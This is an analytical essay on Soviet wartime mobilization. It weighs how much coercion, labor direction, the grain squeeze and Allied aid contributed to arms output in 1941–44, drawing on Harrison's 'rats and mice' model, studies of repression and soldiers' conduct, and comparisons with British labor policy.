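Rats steal food and materials, which help them survive until victory. They also steal machines, livestock and land, which are worth taking mainly if the enemy wins and lets them keep what they stole. Rats can therefore gain from either defeat or victory, while mice gain only if their country holds out.

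Each person's choice affects everyone else's. A new rat, or thief, produces nothing for the war and takes some of what others produce, so defeat becomes more likely. That makes loyalty less rewarding and stolen land more valuable. But another rat also leaves more thieves competing for less loot, and at first makes the police more active.

*The USSR and Total War* (Harrison 2001), an earlier version of the same paper, gives the equations. The country's output is 1 if everybody works and nobody steals. If X is the enemy's output and W is the home output left for the war after theft, the chance of defeat is (X / (X + W))². Two equal countries without rats would each have a one in four chance of defeat. If n is the share of rats, the state's chance of catching any one of them is √(n(1 − n)). This chance rises to one half when half the population are rats, then falls because too few mice are left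 to police them.

Suppose the enemy is equally strong and a tenth of the people are rats. The mice produce 0.90 and the rats steal 0.10, leaving 0.80 for the war. The chance of defeat is (1 / 1.80)², or 31 percent. Each mouse's share of the 0.80 is 0.89, and with a 69 percent chance of avoiding defeat, the expected value of that share is 0.62.

Each rat has stolen goods worth 0.97. He can use them only if the country avoids defeat and the police do not catch him, so their expected value is 0.47. He has also stolen land or equipment worth 1.08, which benefits him only if the country loses, the police have not caught him, and the enemy respects his claim. Harrison puts the chance that the enemy respects it at one half. This adds 0.12, so a rat can expect about 0.58, slightly less than a mouse.

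The same calculation for other shares of rats gives the payoffs below. These numbers only illustrate the model and do not measure anything about the Soviet population.

| Share of rats | Payoff to a mouse | Payoff to a rat |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| 10% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| 50% | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| 95% | 0.12 | 0.18 |

When only 5 percent are rats, people gain more by stealing than by working, so more of them take it up. At 10 percent they no longer do. The share settles at about 9 percent, which is why Harrison expects some theft and absenteeism in any country at war. If the share rose to 50 percent, most rats would do better by going back to work. But above about 89 percent, rats do better than mice again, and everyone still loyal has a reason to give up. Harrison calls this threshold the point of collapse.

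A stronger enemy narrows the gap between the stable share of rats and the point of collapse. Solving Harrison's equations for other values shows that what the enemy offers also matters.

| Enemy's output (home output = 1) | Chance that the enemy lets rats keep stolen assets | Share of rats settles at | Collapse begins above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 9% | 89% |
| 1.5 | 1/2 | 12% | 80% |
| 3 | 1/2 | 28% | 50% |
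| 3.5 | 1/2 | No stable share | Always collapses |
| 3 | 1/4 | 13% | 79% |
| 3 | 0 | 6% | Never collapses |

Russia in 1917 fits this picture fairly well. Peasants could seize the landlords' estates and expect to keep them even if the war was lost, and many soldiers went home to get their share.

### What Stalin, Hitler and Roosevelt changed

Stalin had little to offer loyal citizens, so he made disloyalty more dangerous. Order No. 270 of August 1941 branded soldiers who let themselves be captured as traitors and penalized their families. Order No. 227 of July 1942, known as "Not a step back", put troops behind the front to shoot men who retreated without permission. The state threatened collaborators with death even if the Germans won, which made any German promise less attractive. At home it jailed workers who left their jobs without permission and shot some people who stole food.

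Stalin also tried to make defeat look less likely than it was. He suppressed news of lost battles, and the authorities executed many people for spreading defeatist rumors, some of which may have been true. They closed Moscow and Leningrad to refugees who could describe what was happening at the front, and delayed evacuating civilians from Leningrad and Stalingrad.

Secrecy also did harm. In mid-October 1941, with the Germans close to Moscow, crowds rioted and looted because they wrongly believed that Stalin had left the city. People who distrust official news are more likely to believe such rumors.

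Hitler helped Stalin by offering Russians almost nothing. In the table, a country facing an enemy three times as strong comes fairly close to collapse if "rats", the people who steal, have an even chance of keeping what they take. If that chance falls to one in four, the share of rats drops by more than half and the point of collapse moves from 50 to 79 percent.

American aid sent by President Franklin Roosevelt added about 5 percent to Soviet resources in 1942. An addition that small can matter a great deal to a country close to collapse. In the model, collapse is certain against an enemy 3.25 times as strong, because no share of rats is stable. Raising home output by 5 percent restores a stable share of about 27 percent. Nikita Khrushchev, who later led the Soviet Union, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin told him several times that the country would have lost the war without Allied aid.

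### How close was collapse?

Harrison says that nobody can measure how close the Soviet economy was to collapse in 1942, but that it was undoubtedly close. His equations do not support the claim that it was close. Germany's economy was about 1.5 times as large as the Soviet one that year, and Germany was also fighting Britain and the United States. For an enemy 1.5 times as strong, the equations give a stable share of rats of 12 percent, far below the 80 percent at which the economy collapses.

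Harrison chose his values to illustrate the argument, so the result does not prove that the country was safe. The model also omits the minimum people need to stay alive, which mattered in 1942. A mouse whose ration covers half his energy needs has to find more food or die, and that pushes people toward theft and flight much sooner than the table suggests.

The model also wrongly shares the benefits of holding out only among the mice. A worker who hid in his village would have been spared German rule too if the Red Army won. Self-interest therefore gave people less reason to serve than Harrison's equations imply. Ration cards and the threat of prosecution made up some of the difference, and many people probably felt that they owed something to relatives at the front.

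The chance to take land and machines tempted people mostly near the front. In 1941–42 there were widespread reports of collective farmers secretly agreeing how to divide the fields before the Germans arrived, and looters robbed some of the trains carrying evacuated factories east. A lathe operator in the Urals could not expect to gain property from a German advance any time soon. If he gave up, he would leave for a village or for another plant with better food. The danger in the rear was more like that of 1917, when cities ran short of bread and workers left to look for it.

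### Why German rule was not a way out

At the start of the war many people did not know what German rule would mean. *What Are We Fighting for?* (Edele 2014) quotes townspeople who believed that "the fascists kill Jews and Communists, but don't touch Russians." In the western borderlands, which the Soviet Union had annexed in 1939 and 1940, people greeted the German army as liberators. Some collective farmers farther east did the same, while others waited to see.

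Hitler wanted Soviet land for German settlement and refused to make concessions to win over Russian peasants. The Germans kept the collective farms in most of the occupied territory, which made it easier to take grain. They also let Soviet prisoners of war starve. About three million died in German captivity, most by the spring of 1942.

By 1942 Soviet citizens had less hope of gaining anything by giving up. In 1941 a peasant who hated the collective farm could hope that defeat would bring him land. Since then the Red Army had recaptured some villages around Moscow, and soldiers and journalists had seen what the Germans had done there. Many evacuees in the factory towns had fled the German advance, so they could tell their workmates what they had seen and had strong reasons to want the Germans driven out.

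The closest thing to a test is the northern Caucasus, where the Germans allowed some collective farms to break up. Harrison writes that this encouraged local people to collaborate. The evidence is imperfect, because some of the region's peoples had their own long-standing grievances against Moscow. But it suggests that the Germans could have found many more collaborators if they had offered land everywhere.

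German policy also helps explain why Stalin's threats worked. Order No. 270 made surrender treason, but many soldiers had more to fear from a German prison camp than from the order. By 1942 a soldier had reason to fight on whether he feared Stalin or the Germans more, so historians cannot tell from his behavior alone which fear was stronger.

### How loyal were Soviet workers?

Edele's evidence shows that loyalty was uneven and could disappear quickly. One group of about two hundred soldiers who had decided to go over to the Germans killed the commissars (political officers) who tried to stop them. During the Moscow panic, crowds pulled officials out of their cars, beat them and shouted antisemitic slogans. On 19 October 1941 workers in Ivanovo, a textile city northeast of Moscow, went on strike, wrecked government and party buildings and beat up activists. They demanded "Soviets without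 communists" and discussed whether life would be better under Hitler or Stalin.

These events happened when the Germans were near and the government seemed about to fall. That timing fits Harrison's idea that people defect when they expect defeat. It also suggests that much of the obedience in calmer places depended on the state appearing strong, since a worker who disliked the government had little to gain by opposing it alone.

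Force brought many stragglers back. By 10 October 1941 the NKVD had detained 657,364 soldiers who had become separated from their units. It arrested 25,878 of them and shot 10,201, about 1.6 percent of those detained. Most of the rest went back to the front. The NKVD's willingness to give these men rifles again suggests that most were lost or frightened and that few were committed enemies of the state.

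Goldman and Filtzer put more weight on shared purpose than on fear, which they doubt kept most workers at their posts. In their view, most people on the home front wanted to defeat the invader and accepted great hardship to do it.

Haynes objects that workers in other countries at war supported their governments too. If so, patriotism cannot explain what was distinctive about the Soviet recovery, and it does not prove that Soviet workers approved of Stalin's system. The objection is sound, but it doesn't weaken the case that patriotism kept people working, because a motive common to many countries can still have been necessary in each of them. Soviet workers also endured far worse hunger than British or American ones, so patriotism had to sustain them through greater hardship.

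The records make motives hard to judge. A review in the Australian Book Review praises the thoroughness of Goldman and Filtzer's archival work but notes that it draws mainly on the files of economic agencies and treats people mostly as labor. Such files can show how many people left a factory but rarely why the others stayed. Police reports are biased toward discontent, since an informer had more reason to record a complaint than a day of steady work.

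Propaganda probably helped more by giving people a reason for their hardship than by persuading them that all was well. In November 1941 Soviet newspapers reported that 28 soldiers had died stopping 54 German tanks near Moscow. Military prosecutors found in 1948 that journalists had largely invented the story, and the government kept that finding secret. But much of what the newspapers printed about German atrocities was true, and hungry workers believed it more readily than they had believed reports of Soviet prosperity.

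### Pay and privileges

Higher wages were a weak reason to stay, because a worker who earned a third more could buy very little extra food at peasant-market prices. The extra bread and hot meals that came with war work were a much better reward, and the prospect of losing them by leaving the job also acted as a threat.

Men of military age had a strong reason to keep a skilled job in a war plant, because it often exempted them from the army. A fitter who ran away from a tank factory risked being sent to the front. The exemption cannot explain why women and teenagers stayed, and by then they did much of the work.

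Many people with no family in a village had no better alternative to working. A young woman sent to the Urals might resent her barracks and still want the tanks built. Her home might be under German occupation, and even if she did not love Stalin, she could see that the Germans were worse.

### What repression did to soldiers

No study has measured how fear affected the output of individual Soviet workers. The evidence for soldiers is much better because the Red Army kept records on each man.

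Rozenas, Talibova and Zhukov (2022), in *Fighting for Tyranny*, used the records of 11.6 million soldiers born in Russia. They mapped about two million prewar political arrests and counted those within ten kilometers of each soldier's birthplace. They assumed that people who grew up near many arrests had learned how dangerous the state could be.

The police did not choose places at random, so the researchers compared soldiers born in the same 25-by-25-kilometer square, where the differences in arrests seem to have been largely arbitrary. They also compared places on either side of regional borders, since some regional police chiefs were more zealous than others. The table shows their estimates of the difference between a birthplace with no recorded arrests and one with 32.

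| Outcome | Average | Change, same-square comparison | Change, border comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killed or wounded | 21.4% | +1.8 points | +6.3 points |
| Missing, captured, deserted or punished | 25.6% | −0.4 points | −1.8 points |
| Received a medal for bravery | 17.9% | −0.7 points | −3.1 points |

Soldiers from heavily repressed places were more likely to die or be wounded and less likely to win medals. They also seem to have fled less, though the statistical evidence for this is weaker. Rozenas and colleagues conclude that repression made reluctant soldiers obey but discouraged willing ones from doing more than they had to.

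The army might instead have treated these men differently, by giving them more dangerous tasks or refusing them medals. The researchers cannot rule this out completely, but they consider it unlikely because commanders did not know how many people the police had arrested near a soldier's birthplace, and the pattern also held among men serving in the same units.

Lyall and Zhukov (2025), in *Fratricidal Coercion in Modern War*, studied threats during the war. They followed 1,048 Soviet divisions month by month and counted the NKVD officers in each whose job was to catch deserters and disloyal soldiers, finding ten on average. Doubling that number was associated with a fall of 1.4 percentage points in the share of a division's losses who were missing, a rise of 0.52 points in the share killed, and a fall of 0.34 points in the share of soldiers who received medals.

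Lyall and Zhukov estimate that three more soldiers died for every two whom the NKVD may have stopped from fleeing. This ratio seems to be wrong. They multiply the changes in missing and dead by the average monthly number of each (137 and 549), but those changes are in shares of all recorded losses, which were roughly 1,100 to 1,400 a month. Using total losses, doubling the number of NKVD officers was associated with about 16 to 19 fewer missing and 6 or 7 more dead a month. The threat would then have kept more than two men in place for each additional death.

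They also compared two similar divisions at Leningrad in the autumn of 1941. The 168th had 57 NKVD officers and the 90th had one. In October, prisoners made up 3.7 percent of the 168th's recorded losses and 20.2 percent of the 90th's, while the dead made up 33.9 percent and 18.9 percent, respectively. The 168th counterattacked repeatedly, while the 90th recorded only one counterattack in six weeks. More men in the 90th won medals, but many of them were fighting to escape encirclement. The comparison covers only two divisions, and the 90th had also lost three commanders in three months.

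The NKVD sent more officers to units where it expected men to run away. That would tend to hide a deterrent effect, so the finding that fewer men went missing is fairly convincing. The finding of extra deaths is less certain, since those units may also have had more dangerous tasks. In an earlier draft, *Fratricidal Coercion in Modern War*, Lyall and Zhukov (2023) warn against treating any of the results as proof of cause and effect.

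The published study also covers 526 land battles fought between 1939 and 2011. Armies that posted troops to stop their own men from retreating lost a larger share of their force than other armies and won fewer of their wars (27.8 percent, compared with 37.3 percent). But an army that is already losing is more likely to use such methods, so this does not show that the methods cause defeat.

### Can soldiers stand in for workers?

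The first study is more useful for understanding the factories. Workers came from the same villages and towns as soldiers and had lived through the same arrests, so they probably learned similar lessons about the danger of disobeying. If prewar repression made soldiers more obedient, it may have done the same for workers, even where wartime courts were slow and careless.

The second study is harder to apply to factory workers. A deserter at the front might meet an NKVD patrol within hours and be shot, while a worker who left a war plant had a good chance of evading the police altogether. Factories could also reward people with food and army exemptions, whereas the Red Army, according to Rozenas and colleagues, offered no material rewards for fighting well. Fear must therefore have done less to keep workers in place than to keep soldiers at the front.

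The loss of initiative may also have mattered less in factories. On a production line that made the same tank for years, a worker who did exactly what he was told was useful. Repression probably did more damage among managers and engineers, who had to improvise when steel or workers did not arrive. Yet fear of prison did not stop many directors from illegally hiding absentees and hiring fugitives to meet their plans.

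Both studies compare people who had experienced more coercion with people who had experienced less. Because all of them lived under Stalin, the studies cannot show how many would have fought or worked without any threat. The effects they find are modest. Even in the border comparison, growing up near 32 arrests reduced a soldier's chance of going missing, surrendering, deserting or being punished by less than 2 percentage points, from an average of about 26 percent.

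## How much of the rise in arms output depended on coercion?

Fear seems to have changed the behavior of individual soldiers only modestly, and it probably affected workers no more strongly. But coercion could also have raised arms output by moving people to the plants, lengthening their hours, or taking food and steel from civilians. Judging how much it added requires first working out where the extra weapons came from.

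*Industrial mobilisation for World War II* (Harrison, 2000) gives yearly output from Soviet archives. Between 1940 and 1942, annual production of tanks and self-propelled guns rose from 2,800 to 24,700, guns from 15,000 to 128,000, and combat aircraft from 8,300 to 21,700. To combine these products, *The Soviet Union* (Harrison, 1998) values them at prewar prices and subtracts the materials that the arms plants bought from other industries. On this measure, the defense industry's output grew from 10.5 billion rubles to 38.7 billion over the same period.

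The official Soviet index rose much more slowly than the volume of arms produced because it tracked their value, according to Harrison's *The Volume of Soviet Munitions Output, 1937–1945* (1990). Weapon prices fell by a third between 1940 and 1942, so the index missed much of the growth.

### Workers, hours and output per hour

An industry's output equals the number of workers, times the hours each works, times what each produces in an hour. Harrison's figures make it possible to separate the three, although those for hours cover all of engineering and metalworking, not just the arms plants.

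| | 1942 compared with 1940 | Share of the rise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of workers | 1.57 times | 35% |
| Hours per worker | 1.36 times | 23% |
| Output per hour | 1.73 times | 42% |
| Defense industry output | 3.69 times | 100% |

The shares are calculated with logarithms because the three factors, workforce, hours and output per hour, multiply together. If the plants had kept their 1940 workforce and hours, the gain in output per hour would have raised output by 73 percent. In 1941 output was already 60 percent higher than in 1940, with only about 8 percent more workers.

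These shares are rough because Harrison had no direct count of arms workers and estimated their number from the industry's prices and costs. If the industry had half a million more workers in 1942 than he estimated, extra workers would explain nearly half of the rise and output per hour less than a third. The rise is also measured from 1940, when output per hour across Soviet industry was about an eighth lower than in 1939, so part of the wartime gain was probably recovery.

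### Why an hour's work produced more

Soviet plants made a few models in very long runs. One factory built 15,099 Il-2 attack aircraft. The eight longest runs, each of one model at one factory, accounted for 60 percent of the 142,756 aircraft built from 1941 to 1945, though the other 62 runs averaged only about 900 planes each. At the start of 1944 Germany was still making 42 types of aircraft and 18 types of tanks and armored vehicles, compared with 18 and six in the Soviet Union.

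On a long production run, workers repeat the same task and managers find ways to save time and metal. By 1943 the average Soviet weapon cost three fifths of what it had cost in 1940, and Harrison shows that hours per unit had fallen for weapons from rifles to T-34 tanks. The Soviet army helped by accepting sturdy weapons that rarely changed, while German commanders kept asking for new versions.

Prewar experience also contributed to the rise in output. Soviet industry built nearly 30,000 tanks and more than 40,000 military aircraft between 1930 and 1940. Most of those still in service in 1941 proved unusable or fell to the Germans almost at once, but factories had learned from building them to work with standard, interchangeable parts.

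Harrison credits mass production for Soviet industry's advantage over Germany's in arms output after ruling out other explanations. He finds that Soviet industry had no advantage in prewar productivity, resources or planning, and that it used fewer forced laborers to make weapons. This is a reasonable argument, but he does not test how much of the difference came from strict labor discipline. Arms plants also had first claim on metal, power and food, so some of their advantage over civilian plants must reflect better supplies.

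Vasilii Emel'ianov, a defense manager sent to Cheliabinsk in the autumn of 1941 to restart tank production, recalled that the plant needed a heavy press that would normally take four to six months to install. The managers put camp beds and food beside the site so that work never had to stop, and the press was running within two weeks. His account appeared in a Soviet collection celebrating the home front, so he had reason to leave out quarrels and threats. But orders could hardly have achieved this speed without skilled people who wanted the press to work.

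The state had used force to introduce mass production. In the 1930s it overrode engineers and craftsmen who preferred to adapt designs locally, and its purges of 1937 and 1938 removed many of the people who might have resisted. Earlier coercion therefore contributed to the gain in output per hour. But it may not have been necessary, since American industry had adopted mass production without it.

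Germany gives some idea of how forced labor affected productivity. Foreign workers and prisoners of war in its war production rose from half a million in 1941 to 3.5 million in 1944, when they made up a third of the munitions workforce. Output per worker in munitions more than doubled over the same years, but forced labor does not explain the gain, since half-starved workers probably held the average down. *Machine Tools and Mass Production* (2013), a comparison of German and American metalworking, treats the German productivity figures as a lower bound because forced labor was so widespread.

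### What civilians gave up

More efficient arms plants still needed steel, and their workers needed food. The table shows where the resources for the war came from, in billions of rubles at prewar prices. The last column is national product plus net imports, minus defense spending.

| Year | Gross national product | Net imports, mostly Allied aid | Defense spending | Left for civilian uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
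| 1940 | 253.9 | 0.0 | 43.9 | 210.0 |
| 1942 | 166.8 | 7.8 | 101.4 | 73.2 |
| 1943 | 185.4 | 19.0 | 113.2 | 91.2 |
| 1944 | 220.3 | 22.9 | 117.2 | 126.0 |

National product fell by a third between 1940 and 1942, while defense spending more than doubled. Defense's share of national product rose from 17 to 61 percent. Civilians and the factories and farms that served them were left with about a third of what they had used before.

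The German occupation took away consumers as well as producers. If the Soviet state still had 60 percent of its prewar population in 1942, keeping civilians at their 1940 standard would have required 126 billion rubles. They got 73 billion, 53 billion too little. Defense was taking 50 billion more from domestic output than in 1940, so the shift of resources to the war, rather than the occupation, accounts for nearly the whole gap.

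Food was an exception. Farm output fell by 61 percent while the population fell by about 40 percent, so food per head would have dropped by around a third even if the army had needed no more than before. Mobilization caused part of that drop, since the army had taken men and horses from the farms.

Harrison writes in one paper that total consumption halved in 1942, and in *Stalinism and the Economics of Wartime* (2008) that it fell by about 60 percent. The larger fall fits better with his estimate that consumption per head was about 40 percent below the prewar level at its lowest. Household consumption per worker was lowest in 1943, even though output was recovering, because the government had begun to replace the machinery and stocks that it had let run down in 1942.

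### What Allied aid added

Foreign aid in 1942 amounted to about 5 percent of Soviet resources. Even if all of it went to defense, it covered only 14 percent of the rise in defense spending since 1940, so it cannot explain much of the first surge in arms output.

Aid mattered more in 1943 and 1944, when it added about 10 percent. Between 1942 and 1944, defense spending rose by 15.8 billion rubles and net imports by 15.1 billion, so aid matched almost all of the increase. The country's own resources for defense stayed at about 94 billion rubles a year.

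Aid also reduced the number of people the war needed. Harrison estimates that 17.3 million civilians worked for the war in 1942 and 12.9 million in 1943, including those who supplied the arms plants and fed and clothed the soldiers. He attributes part of this fall to the extra aid.

The ruble figures probably understate how useful the aid was. The Soviet Union made most of its own weapons but relied heavily on imported vehicles, fuel, radios and army rations. Without these imports, it would have had to switch plants from making tanks to making trucks, without the savings of long production runs.

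### Without labor direction

According to a Soviet planning document that Harrison cites, the state mobilized 853,000 workers into the defense industry in 1942, of whom 68,000 (8 percent) were forced laborers supplied by the NKVD. Most of the growth in the arms workforce therefore came from civilian mobilization rather than the camps, which produced only a small share of total output.

If none of the 853,000 workers had come and output per worker had been the same, the defense industry would have produced about 31 percent less in 1942. If half had come without orders and the other half had not come, it would have produced about 16 percent less. In either case, output would still have been at least two and a half times the 1940 level.

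This calculation overstates the loss by treating everyone mobilized during the year as if they had worked all of it. But it also understates the loss, because it leaves out the workers the state sent to the mines, steelworks and building sites that the arms plants depended on, and because a tank plant probably could not have kept its production line running smoothly with a third of its workers missing.

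Many recruits would probably have taken war work without being conscripted. Hundreds of thousands of housewives and pupils had volunteered in 1941, and evacuees needed work and ration cards. But volunteers tend to go where there is housing and family nearby, and some evacuated plants were short of workers even with the call-up. Labor conscription was probably harder to replace by 1943, when the main reserve of workers was in the villages, where people had more food at home and less reason to leave.

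Higher wages could not easily have replaced state direction of labor, because shops and markets together sold only 37 percent as much in 1942 as in 1940, at constant prices. To attract workers, a plant would have had to offer food and housing taken from someone else.

### Without punishment

The labor laws could have raised output by making people work longer and by keeping them in their jobs. Longer hours account for 23 percent of the rise in the table, which is the most the laws can have added directly in this way. Many people would have worked overtime without the threat of prosecution, especially when the Germans were near Moscow.

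Between 1939 and 1941 the average industrial worker's hours rose by about 29 percent, but output per hour fell by 18 percent, so output per worker rose by only 6 percent. Harrison suspects that the fall was due more to shortages, the purges and rapid rearmament than to tiredness. The invasion also disrupted the second half of 1941. If he is right, the state's earlier pressure on the economy had already cancelled out much of the output that the longer working day was meant to add.

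How much a plant gained by keeping workers depended on how easily it could replace them. Suppose a new worker produces half as much as an experienced one for the first three months. If 1.7 percent of the workforce leaves every month, as at Combine 179 in 1943, the plant loses between 2 and 3 percent of its output. At 6.6 percent a month, the rate in steelmaking before the decree of June 1940, it loses about 10 percent. If the laws explained the whole difference, they would have saved about 7 percent of output.

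The difference is much larger if workers who leave are not replaced. After a year, a plant losing 1.7 percent of its workers a month would still have 81 percent of them, and one losing 6.6 percent would have 44 percent. By 1943, when recruits were scarce, directors had good reason to fear high turnover. But before the war, most workers who left one plant went to another, so the country lost far less labor than the plants did.

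Every Soviet arms plant was subject to the labor laws, so comparing plants cannot separate the laws' effect from that of the bread ration. Still, punishment probably accounts for at most a small part of the rise in output, particularly since most of the tribunals' sentences came too late to contribute to it.

### Without the squeeze

According to Harrison, the state took 38 percent of the grain harvest in 1940 and 47 percent in 1942, while its share of meat rose from 43 to 68 percent. Both meat figures are too high because they compare the live weight of what the state took with the dead weight of what farms produced, but the share did rise.

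If the state had taken the same share of grain in 1942 as in 1940, it would have had 19 percent less to distribute. If the army used half the grain and kept its full supply, the towns would have lost nearly two fifths of theirs. Rations already met only about half of what workers needed, so such a cut would probably have caused much of war industry to collapse.

Even the 1940 share depended on collective farming. Harrison thinks that without it Soviet farms would have produced more in the 1930s and the country would have had more food when the war began. But free peasants would have kept more of it, as they did in the First World War. He concludes that, looking at the war alone, collectivization brought a net gain, although the system had killed millions of people.

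His conclusion depends on how much more free farms would have produced. If peasants had sold 35 percent of their harvest, they would have needed a harvest about a third larger to match the grain the state received in 1942. Nobody can say whether they would have grown that much, but it would have been difficult with so many men and horses in the army.

Some of the squeeze on peasants worked through money. By 1943 food on the peasant markets cost ten times its 1940 price, but farm households had so little to buy that in 1942 they saved nearly two fifths of their cash income. After the war Stalin wiped out much of this money with a currency reform, so many peasants who had sold their food by choice never received anything of value for it.

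### What mobilization cost the arms plants themselves

Taking more from civilians did not always produce more weapons, because arms production relied on civilians to make steel, dig coal and run trains. Between 1940 and 1942, output per worker fell by about a fifth in farming and civilian industry, a third in trade and catering, and more than half in construction. *Total output and the productivity of labour in Soviet industry, 1940-1945*, an earlier study by Harrison, suggested that civilian industry had regained its prewar productivity by 1944, but his later figures put output per worker that year 17 percent below the 1940 level.

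If civilian workers in production, transport and trade had been as productive in 1942 as in 1940, they would have added about 19 billion rubles to national product, half of what the defense industry produced. Coercion caused only part of this loss. The army took skilled men and machinery, plants lacked power, and no labor policy could have prevented all of that. But hunger wore workers out, and the untrained villagers and teenagers who replaced them took time to become useful.

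Harrison thinks the government mobilized too much in 1942. Civilian industry was so short of everything that arms plants risked stopping for lack of metal, parts and power, and gross investment fell to zero. Lowering the defense burden from 61 to 56 percent of national product would have cut defense spending by about 8 percent and given civilians 11 percent more. The economy might have made up the lost defense spending within a year, if the Red Army could have survived until then with less equipment.

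### Was coercion indispensable?

The argument that coercion was indispensable rests largely on time. In 1941 the government had only months to move its factories and replace its lost weapons. Harrison writes that national feeling built up gradually, perhaps over a year or two, and that Stalin's orders, backed by the police, served in its place until then. The coercive measures also supported one another, since conscripts were of little use without bread, and bread depended on the state's control of the harvest. With the army losing and the population already hungry, even a 10 or 15 percent shortfall in weapons might have been more than the country could withstand.

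However, the largest single source of growth in arms output was output per hour, which rose mainly through better production methods that threats do little to bring about. Civilian productivity collapsed while the state was applying the most pressure. *Barbarossa* (Harrison 1992) describes how people moved farm stocks out of the Germans' path and converted factories to war work without waiting for instructions from the Kremlin, often following plans they had drawn up before the war. If local initiative contributed so much, a less brutal government could have relied more on cooperation and wasted fewer lives.

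A poor country that had lost so much farmland could not have tripled its arms output without forcing civilians to give up food and materials, though it could have shared what remained more fairly. Compulsory assignment of workers probably mattered less, accounting for perhaps a sixth of arms output in 1942 if half of the recruits would have come anyway. Punishment looks the least necessary, and the harshest sentences could almost certainly have been dropped without noticeably reducing arms output.

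Nobody can calculate how narrow the Red Army's margin was. If the army could have held with a tenth fewer tanks and guns in 1942, much of the labor coercion was unnecessary even where it raised output. If it could not, measures that added only a few percent to output may have mattered a great deal.

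## Have other states mobilized as hard with less force?

Britain, the United States and Germany also devoted much of their economies to the Second World War. If any of them did so as fully as the Soviet Union while jailing fewer workers and letting fewer people starve, much of the Soviet coercion was probably a choice. But all three were far richer than the Soviet Union, and none lost nearly as much territory as it did in 1941 and 1942. These differences make it hard to tell whether the Soviet Union could have mobilized as fully with less force.

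### How hard did each country mobilize?

The table's military shares and changes in output come from *The economics of World War II* (Harrison 1998), and its workforce shares come from *Resource mobilization for World War II* (Harrison 1988). War industry here mainly means arms, shipbuilding, engineering, metalworking and chemicals.

| | Soviet Union | Germany | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
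| Highest military share of national income, 1939–44 | 61% (1942–43) | 70% (1943) | 55% (1943) | 45% (1944) |
| Largest two-year rise in that share | 44 points | 29 points | 38 points | 32 points |
| Working population in uniform, 1943 | 23% | 23% | 22% | 16% |
| Working population in war industry, 1943 | 31% | 14% | 23% | 19% |
| Change in total output, 1940–43 | −27% | +10% | +14% | +48% |

Germany devoted a larger share of its national income to the war than the Soviet Union did, probably reaching three quarters in 1944. Britain came fairly close to the Soviet level, with a measured gap of six percentage points. The real gap was somewhat wider, because the British share is calculated from a slightly smaller total that leaves out the wear and tear of machines and buildings.

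The Soviet figure for war industry looks too high. Harrison estimated it before the archives opened, relying partly on assumptions about productivity. His later estimate of 12.9 million civilian war workers in 1943 comes to 23 percent of the working population, even though it defines war work more broadly. By that estimate, about 43 percent of working people were in uniform or war work that year, slightly less than Britain's 45 percent. The Soviet share peaked at about 52 percent in 1942.

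The Soviet Union stood out because it raised its military share so fast while its output was falling. Economic growth covered two thirds of the increase in war spending in the United States, just over half in Britain and at most a third in Germany. The Soviet government had to take the whole increase from existing uses or from its allies.

British consumption fell from 79 percent of national spending in 1938 to 52 percent in 1943, but output grew by 27 percent, so total consumption fell by about a sixth. Soviet consumption per head fell by about two fifths. Britain's prewar income per head was also nearly three times the Soviet Union's, so a British family that gave up a sixth of its consumption still lived better than most Soviet families had in peacetime.

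### Britain kept compulsion in reserve

On paper, the British government had as much power over workers as Stalin's. A regulation of May 1940 let the Minister of Labour, Ernest Bevin, direct anyone in the country to do any job anywhere, and set the pay and hours. *Manpower*, a chapter of the British official history of the war economy, describes how he used this power sparingly at first and relied on persuasion.

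Bevin could wait because the factories were not yet ready for a mass of new workers. They lacked machine tools, light alloys and, above all, skilled men to set up the machines and train everyone else. Moving millions of untrained people in 1940 would have achieved nothing. His ministry instead made engineers register, looked for men whose skills were going to waste, and asked them to move. Many did not want to leave their families, sometimes for a job that paid less, and their employers did not want to lose them.

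Because of this restraint, some of the new arms factories finished at the end of 1940 could not start work, as the ministry had not found them a core of skilled men. In July 1941, 20,000 vacancies for skilled workers were still open. Soviet plants also stood idle for lack of workers, despite much harsher laws, so it is unclear how much faster compulsion would have filled the British jobs.

Britain also had spare labor. Between mid-1940 and mid-1941 the armed forces grew by 1.1 million and the munitions industries by 680,000. Unemployment fell by 447,000 over the same year, and textiles, building, shops and other less essential trades lost 953,000 workers. More than half a million women who had not been working took jobs or joined the services.

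These reserves ran out in the summer of 1941, and from then on the government relied more on compulsion. Bevin told Parliament that 2,151,280 women had registered for war work with their age groups by 27 September, and that officials had interviewed more than a quarter of them (Hansard, 1941). A law of December 1941 made unmarried women in their twenties liable for service in the forces, civil defense or industry. Under an order announced in the Ministry of Labour Gazette (1942) in February 1942, employers could hire women aged 20 to 30 only through a labor office or an approved agency. The Soviet Union issued its decree on labor mobilization the same month.

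Both governments began to direct women's labor on a large scale when volunteers ran short. Female employment in Britain rose by 2.2 million between 1939 and 1943, almost six times the increase in the total working population.

Britain also limited how many workers the army could take. In March 1941 Prime Minister Winston Churchill capped the army at about two million men, a limit he later raised slightly. Harrison estimates that Britain could sustain roughly one worker in the defense industries and two in the civilian economy for each soldier. The Soviet government did not get comparable limits working until November 1942, after the army had taken many skilled men from the arms plants.

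### How many British workers went to prison?

Britain also restricted quitting. Under the Essential Work Orders, which began in 1941, workers in listed plants needed an official's permission to leave their jobs. Employers also needed permission to dismiss them and had to guarantee them a minimum weekly wage. The maximum penalty in the lower courts was three months in prison, according to Hansard's *Essential Work Order*, while a Soviet worker who left a war plant faced five to eight years.

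Bevin told Parliament that Britain's Ministry of Labour had prosecuted seven people for leaving essential work without permission by the end of 1941 (Hansard 1942). Soviet courts convicted 311,000 people of quitting in 1941.

British prosecutions became more common later in the war. By the end of 1942 the ministry had prosecuted 8,454 workers for breaking its wartime regulations, and 764 had gone to prison (Hansard, 1943). By the end of February 1944 the courts in England and Wales had dealt with 23,517 workers for offenses that had not existed before the war, and had jailed 1,807 of them (Hansard, 1944). Scotland had another 6,867 prosecutions and 256 prison sentences, according to a later reply in Hansard. The total for Britain was about 30,400 prosecutions, and about one defendant in fifteen went to prison.

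Soviet courts and tribunals passed about 1.5 million sentences for labor offenses in 1943 alone, roughly fifty times Britain's total for almost four years. The workforces were similar in size that year, with about 17 million British civilians working and 19.4 million Soviet wage and salary earners.

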